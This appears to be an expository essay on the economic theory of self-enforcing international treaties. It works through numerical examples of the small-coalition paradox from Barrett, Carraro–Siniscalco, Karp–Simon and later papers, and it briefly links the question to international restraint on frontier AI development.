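# Whether the small-coalition paradox in treaty theory depends on assumed cost and benefit functions, and what follows for frontier AI restraint

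## The participation game and what counts as a small coalition

Suppose that all the countries in a group would be better off if each of them cut its pollution, but no authority can force any of them to do it. A standard model in the economic theory of treaties, in use since the early 1990s, predicts that only a few countries, often two or three, will join an agreement to make the cuts. In some versions, fewer join the more there is to gain. This is the small-coalition paradox. Economists developed the model for environmental treaties, but it applies to any costly restraint by some countries that benefits all of them.

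### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty can create obligations for a state only with that state's consent. A state that has joined must perform the treaty in good faith and may withdraw only in the ways the treaty or the Convention allows.

No authority enforces these rules. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept a punishment if it loses. Because states, unlike firms, cannot rely on courts to uphold their agreements, they need an agreement that each member prefers to stay in, given what the others would do if it left. Economists call such an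 agreement self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats the lack of an enforcer as the essential feature of these treaties.

A country can undermine cooperation by joining a treaty and then cheating, or by never joining. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that theorists had treated these problems as one. International law has a norm that states keep the treaties they sign, but none that they sign in the first place. The models here therefore assume that members comply, and cover only the decision to be a member. Barrett thinks this assumption matters little because the worst a cheat can do to the others is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters leaving will usually deter cheating too.

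The temptation to stay out of the treaty arises because it provides a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it or using it up. Tyler Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show that neighbours can watch from their windows whether or not they bought a ticket. Each would like the others to pay, which is free riding, and the show may never take place. Contributing to a public good can also mean holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts limits on pollution among these cases and treats climate change as a free rider problem among nations. The environmental models call the contribution abatement, meaning a cut in pollution; restraint is the more general word.

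David Hume remarked around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand never could. The participation game expresses mathematically his idea that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones.

### The two stages

The game has N identical countries. In stage one, each decides whether to join a single agreement that is open to all. In stage two, each country abates some amount q, at a cost C(q) that falls on it alone. Total abatement is Q, and every country, member or not, receives the benefit B(Q). A country's payoff is B(Q) − C(q).

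Members and outsiders differ only in what they maximise. An outsider maximises its own payoff, so it abates until one more unit would cost it more than the unit is worth to it. The n members choose their abatement together to maximise their joint payoff, so each abates until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to all n combined. Members therefore abate more than outsiders, and each member abates more when another country joins. In some versions the two groups choose at the same time (simultaneous moves, or Cournot), and in others the coalition moves first (Stackelberg). If each unit of abatement is worth the same regardless of the total, the order makes no difference, because an outsider's best choice doesn't depend on what the coalition does.

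The structure comes from the study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry in which some firms hold back output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The high price is the public good. Outside firms always earn more than members, and George Stigler had concluded in 1950 that the promoter of a merger would get from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". d'Aspremont and colleagues thought this argument incomplete, because a firm that leaves the cartel makes the price fall and may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling freely. They proved that some cartel size is always stable when the number of firms is finite, but that none is stable with a continuum of infinitely small firms, where one departure doesn't change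 the price.

### Stability and the joiner's gain

Treaty theorists still use the same paper's two conditions for a stable coalition. The coalition must be internally stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable, meaning that no outsider would do better by joining. A country deciding whether to leave or join takes the others' membership as given but knows that their abatement will change in response to its move.

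One function covers both conditions. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 2013, call it the joiner's gain:

g(n) = (a member's payoff when there are n members) − (an outsider's payoff when there are n − 1)

The function g(n) measures how much a country gains by being the n-th member instead of staying outside. A coalition of n countries is stable when g(n) ≥ 0, so the n-th member would not gain by leaving, and g(n+1) < 0, so the next country would lose by joining. When all N countries have joined, only g(N) ≥ 0 is required because no country is left to join.

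In an invented case with five countries, each unit of abatement is worth 2 to every country, so B(Q) = 2Q, and abating q units costs a country q². A country outside the coalition then abates 1 unit, and each member of a coalition of n countries abates n units.

| Members | Units per member | Total units | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | g(n) | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
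| none | – | 5 | – | 9 | – | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 59 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 21 | 0 | 81 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 18 | 33 | −3 | 105 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | – | −8 | 125 |

If all five countries join, each gets a net benefit of 25, compared with 9 under no agreement. But the full agreement is unstable, because a country gains by leaving. The country that leaves abates 1 unit instead of 5, which saves it 24 in costs. The other four each cut their abatement from 5 units to 4, so total abatement drops from 25 to 17 and the country that left loses 16 in benefits. Its net gain is 8. In a coalition of three, a country that leaves saves 8 in costs and loses 8 in benefits, so it has no reason to leave.

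Members stay in the coalition only because the others would cut back if they left. This punishment is mild, and it is believable because the remaining members would only be doing what was then best for them.

The zero in the third row makes the stable size depend on a convention about indifferent countries. Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent country joins, which makes three the only stable size. With the weak inequalities of the 1983 paper, two would also count as stable. The model doesn't determine which three countries join, because all the countries are identical and each would rather be one of the two outside.

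One can find a stable coalition by starting with a single country and adding members as long as g stays at zero or above. The stable coalition is the last one before g turns negative or, if g never does, the coalition of all countries. This is essentially how d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists. But the search finds only the smallest stable coalition. The definitions allow g to rise above zero again at larger sizes, in which case a larger coalition is also stable.

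### Marginal cost and its curvature

How g behaves further up depends a good deal on marginal cost, the cost of one further unit of abatement.

Someone who wants to make fewer car trips each week could put a dollar value on the trouble of giving up each one. They would give up the easiest trip first, such as an errand round the corner, and each later one would be harder to give up. If the five trips cost $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 to give up, marginal cost rises in a straight line. If they cost $1, $2, $4, $8 and $16, it rises faster and faster, so it is convex. If there is a bus, the errand is still the easiest trip to give up, but the bus can replace almost any of the others for about the same fare and wait. The costs might then be $4, $7, $9, $10 and $10.50. Marginal cost still rises, but more and more slowly, so it is concave.

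In all three versions, each trip costs more to give up than the last. Standard economic theory requires only this, as Karp and Simon point out; which way the marginal cost curve bends is a further assumption. The bend matters for treaties because a new member makes the coalition willing to accept a higher marginal cost of abatement. This leads to little extra abatement where the curve is steep, but where it flattens out, every member abates much more, so a country has more to gain by joining.

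### Two claims in one paradox

*Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gives the usual form of the paradox, in which participation is low where full cooperation would achieve a lot, and high only where it would achieve little. This form combines two claims, and a model can support either one without the other. The size claim is that stable coalitions are small. The inverse claim is that they are smallest when the gains from cooperation are largest. The gains are the difference in total welfare between full cooperation and every country acting alone.

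The five-country example supports only the size claim. Its gains from cooperation are 125 − 45 = 80. Halving the cost of abatement doubles every payoff in the table and raises the gains to 160, but the stable coalition still has three members. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, notes in a footnote that the inverse link between gains and coalition size doesn't hold when benefits are linear and costs are quadratic, as they are here.

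To illustrate the inverse claim, suppose instead that each of the five countries either contributes one unit, at a cost of 3.50, or contributes nothing, and that each unit is worth 1 to every country. A coalition then contributes only if it has at least four members, because with three, each member would pay 3.50 and get back only 3. Four is also the stable size. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing and it gets nothing, while the fifth country has no reason to join because it already gets the benefit of four units for free. If each unit is worth 2 instead, contributing becomes worthwhile with two members, and the stable coalition shrinks to that size even though the gains from full cooperation rise from 7.50 to 32.50. Kolstad explains that the stable coalition is the smallest one for which contributing is worthwhile, so it can be smaller when there is more to gain.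 In the first case, though, the stable coalition includes four of the five countries, which few people would call small.

"Small" needs careful interpretation. Barrett found in 1998 that for some problems three countries are already too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others even 200 are few enough. The number of members is also a poor guide to how much a coalition achieves. For linear benefits and quadratic costs, Karp and Simon calculate that a coalition of three secures 12(N − 2) / [N(N − 1)²] of the possible gains, where N is the number of countries in the world. That share is 100 per cent with three countries, 45 per cent with five, about 12 per cent with ten, and about 0.03 per cent with 200.

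Each of these numbers, like most in the literature, came from particular functions. Karp and Simon explain that the game is hard to analyse, so almost everyone who worked on it picked specific functional forms, such as linear benefits or quadratic costs. The difficulty was there from the start. The 1983 cartel paper's worked example used linear demand and quadratic costs, and three was the only stable cartel size in any industry of four or more firms. The paper left open whether the cartel's share would also shrink as the industry grew under more general demand and cost functions.

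Barrett's FAO report gives results for four pairs of benefit and cost functions. Depending on the pair, and for one pair on the parameter values, the stable coalition has no members, two, three, or any number up to all N countries. Barrett still concluded that with many countries a treaty can do little for global welfare, and he called this result robust. It held for all four pairs, but none of them has concave marginal cost, so this conclusion may also depend on the functions chosen.

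The question matters for frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the United States and China must pace its development. No court could hold either government to a deal to do so. How far the pessimism about environmental treaties applies to AI depends on whether the costs and benefits of restraint have the same shape as those that led to that pessimism.

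## 1992 to 1999: the models that predicted small coalitions

Karp and Simon list Michael Hoel (1992), Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), and Scott Barrett (1994) among the first economists to apply the participation game to environmental treaties. The models of this period differ in their cost and benefit functions and in whether the coalition moves first. These differences largely determined whether a model supported the size claim or the inverse claim.

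### Linear benefits and quadratic costs

In the simplest version, every unit of abatement is worth the same and marginal cost rises linearly. Karp and Simon normalize the value of each unit to 1 for every country, so B(Q) = Q, and write the cost as C(q) = q²/(2M). Marginal cost is then q/M, so a larger M means cheaper abatement. An outsider abates until its marginal cost reaches 1, at M units, and each member of a coalition of n countries abates until its marginal cost reaches n, at nM units.

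When an n-th country joins, it raises its own abatement from M to nM, an increase of (n − 1)M. Each of the other n − 1 members abates M more than before, which adds another (n − 1)M. The new member gets the benefit of all 2(n − 1)M extra units, while its own cost rises from M/2 to n²M/2. The joiner's gain is the difference:

g(n) = 2(n − 1)M − (n² − 1)M/2 = M(n − 1)(3 − n)/2

This equals M/2 for the second member, zero for the third and −3M/2 for the fourth, and it keeps falling after that. The benefit of joining grows in proportion to n − 1, but the cost grows with the square of n. M multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect where g turns negative. The stable coalition therefore has three members, however much abatement costs and however large or small the gains from cooperation are.

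The share of the possible gains that three members secure can be calculated in the same way. Each member abates 2M more than it would alone, so together they add 6M units, worth 6MN to all N countries. Their extra costs are 12M, which leaves a net gain of 6M(N − 2). Full cooperation would gain MN(N − 1)²/2. The ratio of these two gains is the share stated earlier, 12(N − 2)/[N(N − 1)²], in which M cancels out. For a hundred countries it is 0.12 per cent. In a ten-country example in Barrett's FAO report, total net benefits are 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with the stable treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation.

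These functions therefore strongly support the size claim, but they don't support the inverse claim if the gains vary because abatement becomes cheaper or more valuable. If the gains are larger because there are more countries, the coalition still has three members but secures a smaller share.

But the number three depends on the convention that an indifferent country joins, because g(3) is exactly zero. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a 2015 collection from the Italian research institute FEEM) defines stability more strictly. A member must lose by leaving, and an outsider must lose by joining. With linear benefits and quadratic costs, no coalition passes that test. A coalition of two fails because the third country wouldn't lose by joining, and a coalition of three fails because its members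 wouldn't lose by leaving. Any small cost of signing would also break the tie and leave two members.

None of this makes large coalitions stable, since g(4) is well below zero. But it means that we can learn very little about treaties from the difference between coalitions of two and three, which the literature often reports as a result. Several agreements on locusts and plant pests, one of which had 22 members, lapse if membership falls below three. Barrett notes this in his FAO report but warns against reading too much into it.

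### Paying outsiders to join

A coalition of three could offer other countries money to join. Carraro and Siniscalco proved that, without some form of commitment, such payments would not enlarge the coalition if its members could spend only what they gained from the enlargement.

The five-country example from the start, in which each unit of abatement is worth 2 to every country and abating q units costs q², shows why. In a coalition of three, each member gets 13 and each outsider 21. If a fourth country joined, all four members would get 18. The newcomer would lose 3 and the three original members would gain 5 each, so they could compensate it by paying 1 each, which would leave them with 17. But any one of them could then leave and get 21, because three members would remain. Without the payment, an original member would gain 3 by leaving the coalition of four, and the payment raises that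 gain to 4.

The result changes if the three original members commit to stay whatever happens. If all five countries cooperate, each gets 25 before any payments, while a single outsider would get 33. The three therefore have to pay the other two 8 each to keep them in, or 16 in total. Expanding the coalition from three to five raises the original members' combined payoff by 36 before these payments, so each ends up with about 19.7 instead of 13.

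Carraro and Siniscalco describe four such schemes and point out that they demand less than a commitment by every country. But the schemes only work if a few countries can bind themselves, which the model assumes the others can't do, and the paper doesn't explain where this ability comes from. The schemes do show that a shortage of money isn't the obstacle in this model, since there is enough to pay every country to cooperate if some of the paying countries can be trusted to stay in the coalition.

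### Steeper costs, and benefits that level off

Barrett also tried a cost function that, according to Karp and Simon, researchers had already used to estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gases. Its marginal cost rises ever faster, without limit, as abatement approaches a maximum. With linear benefits, the stable coalition then has two members. When a third country joins, the first two will accept a higher marginal cost, but because the curve steepens, they add less abatement than they would if it were a straight line. A third country was exactly indifferent to joining when marginal cost was a straight line, so even a slight upward bend keeps it out.

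The other obvious change is to let benefits level off. Suppose there are ten countries, and the first unit of total abatement is worth 10 to each of them, with the value of further units falling steadily to zero at a total of 100. Each country's benefit from total abatement Q is then B(Q) = 10Q − Q²/20. Abating q units costs a country kq²/2, where a larger k means more expensive abatement, so both functions are now quadratic.

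If members and outsiders choose at the same time, outsiders abate less when a coalition forms, because each unit is worth less to them when others abate more. When k = 1, every country acting alone abates 5 units. If two form a coalition, each raises its abatement to 9.1 units, but the other eight drop to about 4.5, which cancels more than 40 per cent of the pair's extra effort. Each member of the pair gets 355.4, compared with 362.5 under no agreement, so the pair doesn't form. When k = 10, abatement is so expensive that countries do little of it, the outsiders cancel only 7 per cent, and a pair is stable. A third country never joins. Quadratic benefits and costs with simultaneous moves therefore give a coalition of at most two, though the result is usually summarised as a coalition of two.

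Outsiders cancel even more of the coalition's effort if marginal cost is constant and benefits level off. If both sides choose at the same time, outsiders cut their abatement by one unit for every unit the coalition adds, until they abate nothing. Barrett's FAO report gives a stable coalition size of zero for this pair of functions.

### When the coalition moves first

Barrett's 1994 article, which followed a 1992 working paper of the same title, kept the two quadratic functions but let the coalition commit to its abatement before the outsiders chose theirs. The inverse claim comes mainly from this model. According to Barrett's FAO report, the stable coalition can be any size from zero to N, depending on the parameters, but many countries sign only when full cooperation would achieve very little more than no agreement.

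The ten-country example reproduces the pattern. Only the cost parameter k changes from row to row.

| k | Gains from full cooperation | Stable size | Share of gains secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 158 | 4 | 11% |
| 1 | 920 | 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,674 | 2 | 6% |
| 100 | 361 | 2 | 4% |

When abatement costs very little, all ten countries join the treaty, but it adds little because they would do nearly all the worthwhile abatement without it.

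Countries stay because a coalition that moves first can leave some of the abatement to others. Suppose k = 0.01 and all ten countries are in the coalition, each abating 10 units. If one leaves and everyone then chooses simultaneously, the leaver cuts its abatement to 1.2 units, the other nine raise theirs to 11 each to fill the gap, and the leaver is much better off. If the nine choose first, they cut back slightly, to 9.7 units each, knowing that the leaver will find it worthwhile to make up much of the shortfall. The leaver then abates 11.8 units, more than it did as a member, and total abatement is lower, so it gains nothing by leaving.

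The same advantage can make a small coalition worse for the environment than no treaty. With k = 0.25, each country abates 8 units without a treaty. If two countries form a coalition and move first, they abate only 4.2 units each. The other eight raise their abatement to 8.7 units each, but the total still falls from 80 to about 78. Members abate more than they would without a treaty only if the coalition has at least four countries.

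The inverse claim holds in only one direction. The large coalitions in the table all have small gains, but the small coalition in the last row has only moderate gains. Membership is again a poor measure of success, because the three countries in the fourth row raise total welfare by about 205, while the ten in the first row raise it by 0.4.

The result also depends on the country that leaves being able to abate 11.8 units. If the 100 units at which benefits run out are the world's total emissions, each country emits only 10, so the country that leaves would have to abate more than it emits. From 2001, economists argued about whether a model should allow this.

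### The Montreal Protocol as a test

Barrett's FAO report calls the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, perhaps the greatest challenge to the theory. The treaty imposes harsh obligations, and almost every country has joined. Barrett answers that the gap between cooperating and acting alone was small. A 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. If it took the same measures alone, it would still get benefits of $1,373 billion at the same cost. The United States had already banned the chemicals in aerosols in the late 1970s.

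These figures show that the United States had reason to act whatever others did, but not that the world gained little from cooperation. Action by other countries was worth another $2,202 billion to the United States alone, and those gains count as small only if the other countries would also have acted without a treaty. Barrett accepted in 1998 that poorer countries needed an inducement. The protocol provided one through a fund that covered their extra costs, and it banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The participation game includes neither a fund nor a trade ban, so the protocol's membership is weak evidence for or against the game.

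The size of the cuts agreed in treaties provides more evidence. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, reports that the few studies of these cuts found them close to what countries would have made out of self-interest, and names the Montreal and Kyoto protocols and two European protocols on sulphur. That fits the pattern of many members and little achieved, but it would also fit negotiators deliberately setting modest targets so that more countries will sign. Karp and Simon mention later models in which such modest treaties do better than ambitious ones. This can't happen in Barrett's game, because members always choose whatever is best for them jointly.

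### On/off abatement

The clearest case of the inverse claim came later, in Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. In Karp and Simon's presentation of it, each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, and a country can abate up to one unit at a constant marginal cost c greater than 1. Because marginal cost is constant, a country never has a reason to stop halfway, so this is the on/off choice of the earlier example, with c in place of 3.50. A coalition again abates only if it has at least c members.

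A country that joins gains nothing if the coalition is still below that threshold, n − c if it brings the coalition up to the threshold, and 1 − c, which is negative, if it joins later. The stable size is therefore c rounded up to a whole number.

With five countries and c = 1.5, two countries join and raise total welfare by 7 out of a possible 17.5. With c = 4.2, all five join and raise it by the full possible gain of 4. Participation is higher where there is less to gain, consistent with the inverse claim, but the coalition of two still raises welfare more than the coalition of five.

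Total welfare equals (N − c) times the size of the stable coalition, where c is the cost of abatement. It falls as c rises between two whole numbers, then jumps when c passes a whole number because the coalition needs another member. With five countries, cutting c from 2.1 to 2.0 shrinks the coalition from three members to two and lowers total welfare from 8.7 to 6. Karp and Simon note that, in this model, efforts to make abatement more efficient may be counter-productive.

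This model doesn't support the size claim, since any number of countries up to N can be stable. But its large coalitions depend heavily on how indifferent countries behave. When c = 4.2, the first four countries to join gain nothing until a fifth joins. If indifferent countries stayed out instead of joining, having no coalition would be just as stable as having all five cooperate. So when the gains are small, the model produces large coalitions only if countries are willing to sign a treaty that has no effect yet.

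### Full cooperation in a repeated game

All of these models describe a game played once, whereas governments meet repeatedly and can punish each other for past behaviour. In a repeated game, any number of countries can in principle sustain full cooperation, as long as they care enough about the future. Considered alone, this result would remove the paradox. The countries could all adopt a strategy that game theorists call Grim, in which each cooperates until any country fails to, then never cooperates again. In his FAO report, Barrett calculates that, for linear benefits and quadratic costs, this works for any number of countries if a payoff next period is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now.

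Barrett's 1998 paper on international cooperation argues that Grim isn't believable. Once one country has cheated, all of them would be better off resuming cooperation than punishing each other for ever, and their diplomats can agree to do so. A treaty therefore needs punishments that the other countries would still want to carry out after a country had cheated. Game theorists call such punishments renegotiation-proof. Barrett used this requirement to try to prove the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that only small groups can sustain cooperation.

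In the model, each country either cooperates or defects. If z countries cooperate, a country that defects gets bz, and one that cooperates gets dz − c, where d is at least as large as b. The treaty uses a strategy called Getting-Even. A country that has cheated must make amends by cooperating for a period while all the others defect. During that period, each of the others gets b, because one country is cooperating. If they forgave the cheat early, each would get dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large as dN − c, which gives the limit on the number of countries:

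N ≤ (b + c)/d

An appendix shows that no milder punishment would do better. At most two countries can sustain full cooperation when b and d are both 3 and c = 4. The limit rises to four when b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10. It reaches 150, roughly the number of countries in the world in 1984, when b and d are both 1 and c = 149.

The gains from full cooperation are N(dN − c), which fall as c rises and increase as d rises. The limit on N rises with c and falls with d. In a world of 150 countries, full cooperation would yield total gains of 66,900 under payoffs that let only two countries cooperate, but only 150, or 1 per country, under payoffs that let all 150 cooperate. This is because countries are tempted to forgive a defector exactly when cooperation is worth a lot, and that temptation undermines the threat of punishment.

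This model has the same payoffs as on/off abatement. Each country acts fully or not at all, at a constant cost, and the benefits are linear. Barrett also solved the participation game for these payoffs and found that, when b equals d, the two models give the same limit on full cooperation. The inverse claim may therefore depend as much on the all-or-nothing choice as on renegotiation. If so, this model is not fully independent support for the claim, even though its argument about renegotiation has no counterpart in the participation game.

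Barrett's FAO report uses a repeated game with different functions, in which benefits level off and each unit of abatement costs the same. With these functions, the participation game produces no coalition. In the repeated game, when the unit cost falls from 0.99 to 0.75 and then to 0.65, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 88 and then to 102. For a given number of countries, the gains from cooperation fall by more than half, because each country abates more on its own when abatement is cheaper. The inverse link therefore appears here too, and Barrett concludes that where the gains are large, few countries, if any, can sustain an agreement.

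The report's figures don't support such a general conclusion. Multiplying both the unit cost and the amount of abatement at which benefits run out by ten leaves the limits at 67, 88 and 102, but multiplies the gains by a hundred. So 102 countries can sustain full cooperation in some cases where the gains are more than forty times those in a case where only 67 can. The inverse link between gains and cooperation holds when only the unit cost changes, but not when the size of the problem changes with it.

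Carraro and Siniscalco chose a one-shot game because they thought governments would not punish one another in this way. Cutting pollution often involves large investments that a country can't undo, so it can't easily start polluting again to punish a cheat. The extra pollution may also hurt the punishing country first, and it would not affect only the cheat. If Carraro and Siniscalco are right, one-shot models are the better guide, although these also assume that the remaining members abate less when one leaves.

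### Which claim each model supports

Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman later called the inverse pattern the "paradox of international agreements". The models of the 1990s do not contain the single finding this name suggests. Every specification in the table that has the inverse pattern allows large coalitions for some costs and benefits, so none combines the pattern with coalitions that are always small.

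| Benefits | Costs | Timing | Stable size | Always small? | Large only when gains are small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Quadratic | Makes no difference | 3, by a tie | Yes | No |
| Linear | Marginal cost rises ever faster | Makes no difference | 2 | Yes | No |
| Level off | Quadratic | Simultaneous | 2 or none | Yes | No |
| Level off | Constant per unit | Simultaneous | None | Yes | No |
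| Level off | Quadratic | Coalition first | Up to N | No | Yes |
| Linear | On/off | Makes no difference | c rounded up | No | Yes |
| Linear | On/off | Repeated game | Full cooperation for N up to (b + c)/d | No | Yes |

Economists knew early on that the choice of functions mattered. Carraro and Siniscalco wrote in 1993 that stable coalitions are generally small regardless of the number of countries, but added in a footnote that Barrett had found large ones in 1991 with a particular welfare function. Nobody worked out which property of the functions was responsible until an analysis of general cost functions in 2013.

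## From 2001: the dispute over limits on how much a country can abate

Economists first challenged the early results because Barrett's 1994 model let some countries abate more than they emitted, which no real country could do. In the ten-country example with very low-cost abatement (k = 0.01), all ten countries stayed in the coalition only because a country that left would have abated 11.8 units, more than the 10 it emitted. If the model's large coalitions depended on impossible choices, perhaps only its small ones were realistic. The two sides argued in working papers for several years, and both published in 2006.

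### Excluding the cases where the limit matters

*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) rewrites Barrett's model in terms of emissions instead of abatement. A country benefits from its own emissions, because it produces goods by emitting, and suffers damage from every country's emissions. Abating means emitting less, so its cost is the production the country gives up. With quadratic functions, the outcome depends on the number of countries, n, and on γ, the slope of marginal damage divided by the slope of marginal benefit from emitting. In the ten-country example γ = 0.1/k, so low abatement costs and high damage have the same effect, which is to raise γ.

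They then admitted only those values of γ that keep emissions positive. A coalition of s countries that moves first chooses positive emissions when

[1 + γ(n − s)]² > γs(n − s)

and this holds for every possible s if

γ < 4/[n(n − 4)]

Under this condition, they found that with more than four countries there is exactly one stable size, either two, three or four. A stable size of four is rare, and with five countries it requires γ to lie between about 0.797 and the limit of 0.8.

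They also found that each member's payoff in the stable coalition is close to the lowest it could be in a coalition of any size. In the ten-country example with k = 2, the stable coalition has three members, and each gets 280. Each would get 267 without a treaty and 417 with full cooperation.

But the condition excludes many cases. With ten countries, it requires k to be above 1.5, which leaves only the last two of the six rows in the earlier table, where the stable coalition has two members. With 200 countries, γ has to be below 1/9,800. Some of the excluded cases are sensible. When k = 1, three countries form a coalition and each abates 7.9 of its 10 units. That case fails the test only because coalitions of five to eight countries, which aren't stable, would set each member's abatement slightly above 10 units.

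### Letting countries stop at the limit

Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, objected to this approach. They kept the high-damage cases and required each country to choose emissions of zero or more, so a country that would otherwise choose negative emissions emits nothing. Economists call a choice at the limit of what is possible a corner solution. Rubio and Ulph found it with the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard mathematical rules for finding a best choice that may lie at such a limit.

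When marginal damage is low, they also find a small coalition of at most three members. When marginal damage is high enough, all countries join, as in Barrett's simulations.

One might expect the limit to destroy the full coalition, because a country that leaves can no longer be pushed into abating 11.8 units. The ten-country example with k = 0.01 shows why it doesn't:

1. As members, all ten countries abate 9.99 units each, so total abatement is 99.9.
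2. If one leaves, the other nine move first and abate 9.89 units each, or 89 in total.
3. If the leaver now abates all 10 of its units, the total is 99. At that point one more unit would be worth 10 − 99/10 = 0.1 to it, and its tenth unit also costs 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. So it abates all 10.
4. The leaver therefore abates slightly more than it did as a member, total abatement is lower, and it has lost by leaving.

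The nine only need the leaver to abate as much as it can, and they can bring that about by leaving just enough pollution for it to clean up. Capping every country's abatement at 10 units doesn't change the stable size in any of the six rows of the earlier table. All ten countries join once k is about 0.013 or lower, with or without the cap.

This is why Rubio and Ulph conclude that Barrett's main results survive even though his analysis can imply negative emissions. Large coalitions still form and still achieve little, because at k = 0.01 a country acting alone already abates 9.9 of its 10 units.

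The two papers therefore don't disagree about what happens when damage is low. The limit of four members comes from leaving out the cases with high damage, so it isn't a finding about those cases. Rubio and Ulph's treatment seems better, because a real limit on abatement changes what countries can choose but doesn't stop damage from being high.

### Producing less or cleaning up more

In both 2006 papers, a country has only one way to pollute less. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis returned to the problem with a co-author and gave countries two. In Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, a country chooses its emissions e, which come from production, and separately chooses how much pollution x to clean up. Its payoff is

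B(e) − D(E − X) − C(x)

where B is the benefit from production, D the damage from the world's net emissions, and C the cost of cleaning up. A country can now cut its net emissions to almost nothing while its factories keep running, so large coalitions no longer require negative production.

The coalition chooses its emissions before outsiders do, and two effects influence that choice in opposite directions. Members take account of the damage their emissions do to one another, which leads them to pollute less. But they also know that outsiders will clean up more if the coalition cleans up less, which tempts them to pollute more. Diamantoudi and colleagues credit McGinty (2020) with first explaining the paradox by these two effects, in a model where countries choose only abatement.

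The temptation is stronger in a small coalition, which has many outsiders to lean on and few members to protect. At some critical size the two effects cancel, and everyone behaves as if there were no treaty. For quadratic functions the critical size is

[δ + (1 + γδ)n] / (1 + δ + γδ)

where δ is the slope of marginal clean-up cost divided by the slope of marginal damage. The stable coalition in their example is the next whole number above this. As cleaning up gets cheaper, outsiders respond more strongly to whatever the coalition leaves undone. The coalition's first move is then worth more, and both the critical size and the stable size go up.

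*Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first in choosing*, a later version by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, works this out for ten countries with γ just under the 2006 limit. The stable sizes below come from that paper, and the gains follow from its functions and parameter values.

| Clean-up cost (δ) | Stable size | Gains from full cooperation | Gains secured |
|---|---|---|---|
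| Cleaning up impossible | 3 | 5,071 | 1,255 |
| 1.637 | 5 | 264 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 48 | 8 |
| Close to 0 | 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the third row, each of the seven members gets 283.8, compared with 283.7 without a treaty. Each of the three outsiders gets 286.2, so most of the small improvement goes to them. The three members in the first row achieve about 160 times as much as these seven.

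Diamantoudi and colleagues argue that none of this is paradoxical. Where cleaning up is cheap, countries do it for their own benefit. They then have little reason to free-ride, which allows a large coalition, but also little to gain from a treaty. This seems right for their example, and it also explains the top row of Barrett's table.

These results all depend on the coalition moving first. If members and outsiders choose at the same time, quadratic functions again limit the coalition to two members, and treating cleanup as a separate choice makes no difference.

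### How much the general functions confirm

The 2022 version claims to confirm the paradox of cooperation with general rather than particular functions, but it still restricts their shape. The benefit from production must be strictly concave, so that each further unit of emissions is worth less than the last. Damage and clean-up cost must be strictly convex, so that marginal damage and marginal cost rise. These conditions exclude the linear abatement benefits that many 1990s models assumed, because linear benefits correspond to damage that rises in a straight line.

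The assumptions do not settle whether marginal cost rises at an increasing or a decreasing rate, and a decreasing rate can support large coalitions in Karp and Simon's model. The proofs also depend on how marginal curves bend. The 2022 version states that the critical size is always larger when countries can clean up as well as produce less. The later version limits this claim to marginal benefit and marginal damage curves that are straight or bend in particular directions. With other curves, the result could in theory fail.

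Diamantoudi and colleagues argue that a stable coalition can't achieve much more than no treaty, however far it is above the critical size, because members are worst off at the critical size. This doesn't follow, because in their own results members become better off as the coalition grows beyond that size. They also write that, for general functions, the stable size could be far from the critical size, and that they can't rule out another, larger stable coalition. A stable coalition well above the critical size might therefore achieve a good deal. Their quadratic example doesn't have one, but their general argument doesn't rule it out.

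So the claim that large coalitions achieve little is well supported for quadratic functions but only plausible for the wider class. The 2022 version acknowledges that the pessimistic result depends on several assumptions, and cites Karp and Simon, and Barrett's later work on technology, as exceptions.

Later papers have strengthened the case for the narrower claim. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *International Environmental Agreements and the Paradox of Cooperation*, derived the stable sizes mathematically and described many of their results as generalisations of the two 2006 papers and McGinty's. In 2024 Finus and colleagues gave a full proof of Barrett's paradox, including the actual and potential gains, which earlier work had mostly studied by simulation. Barrett's pattern was therefore not an accident of the numbers he tried, but the proof doesn't establish that it holds for cost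 and benefit functions of a different shape.

### The limit as an assumption

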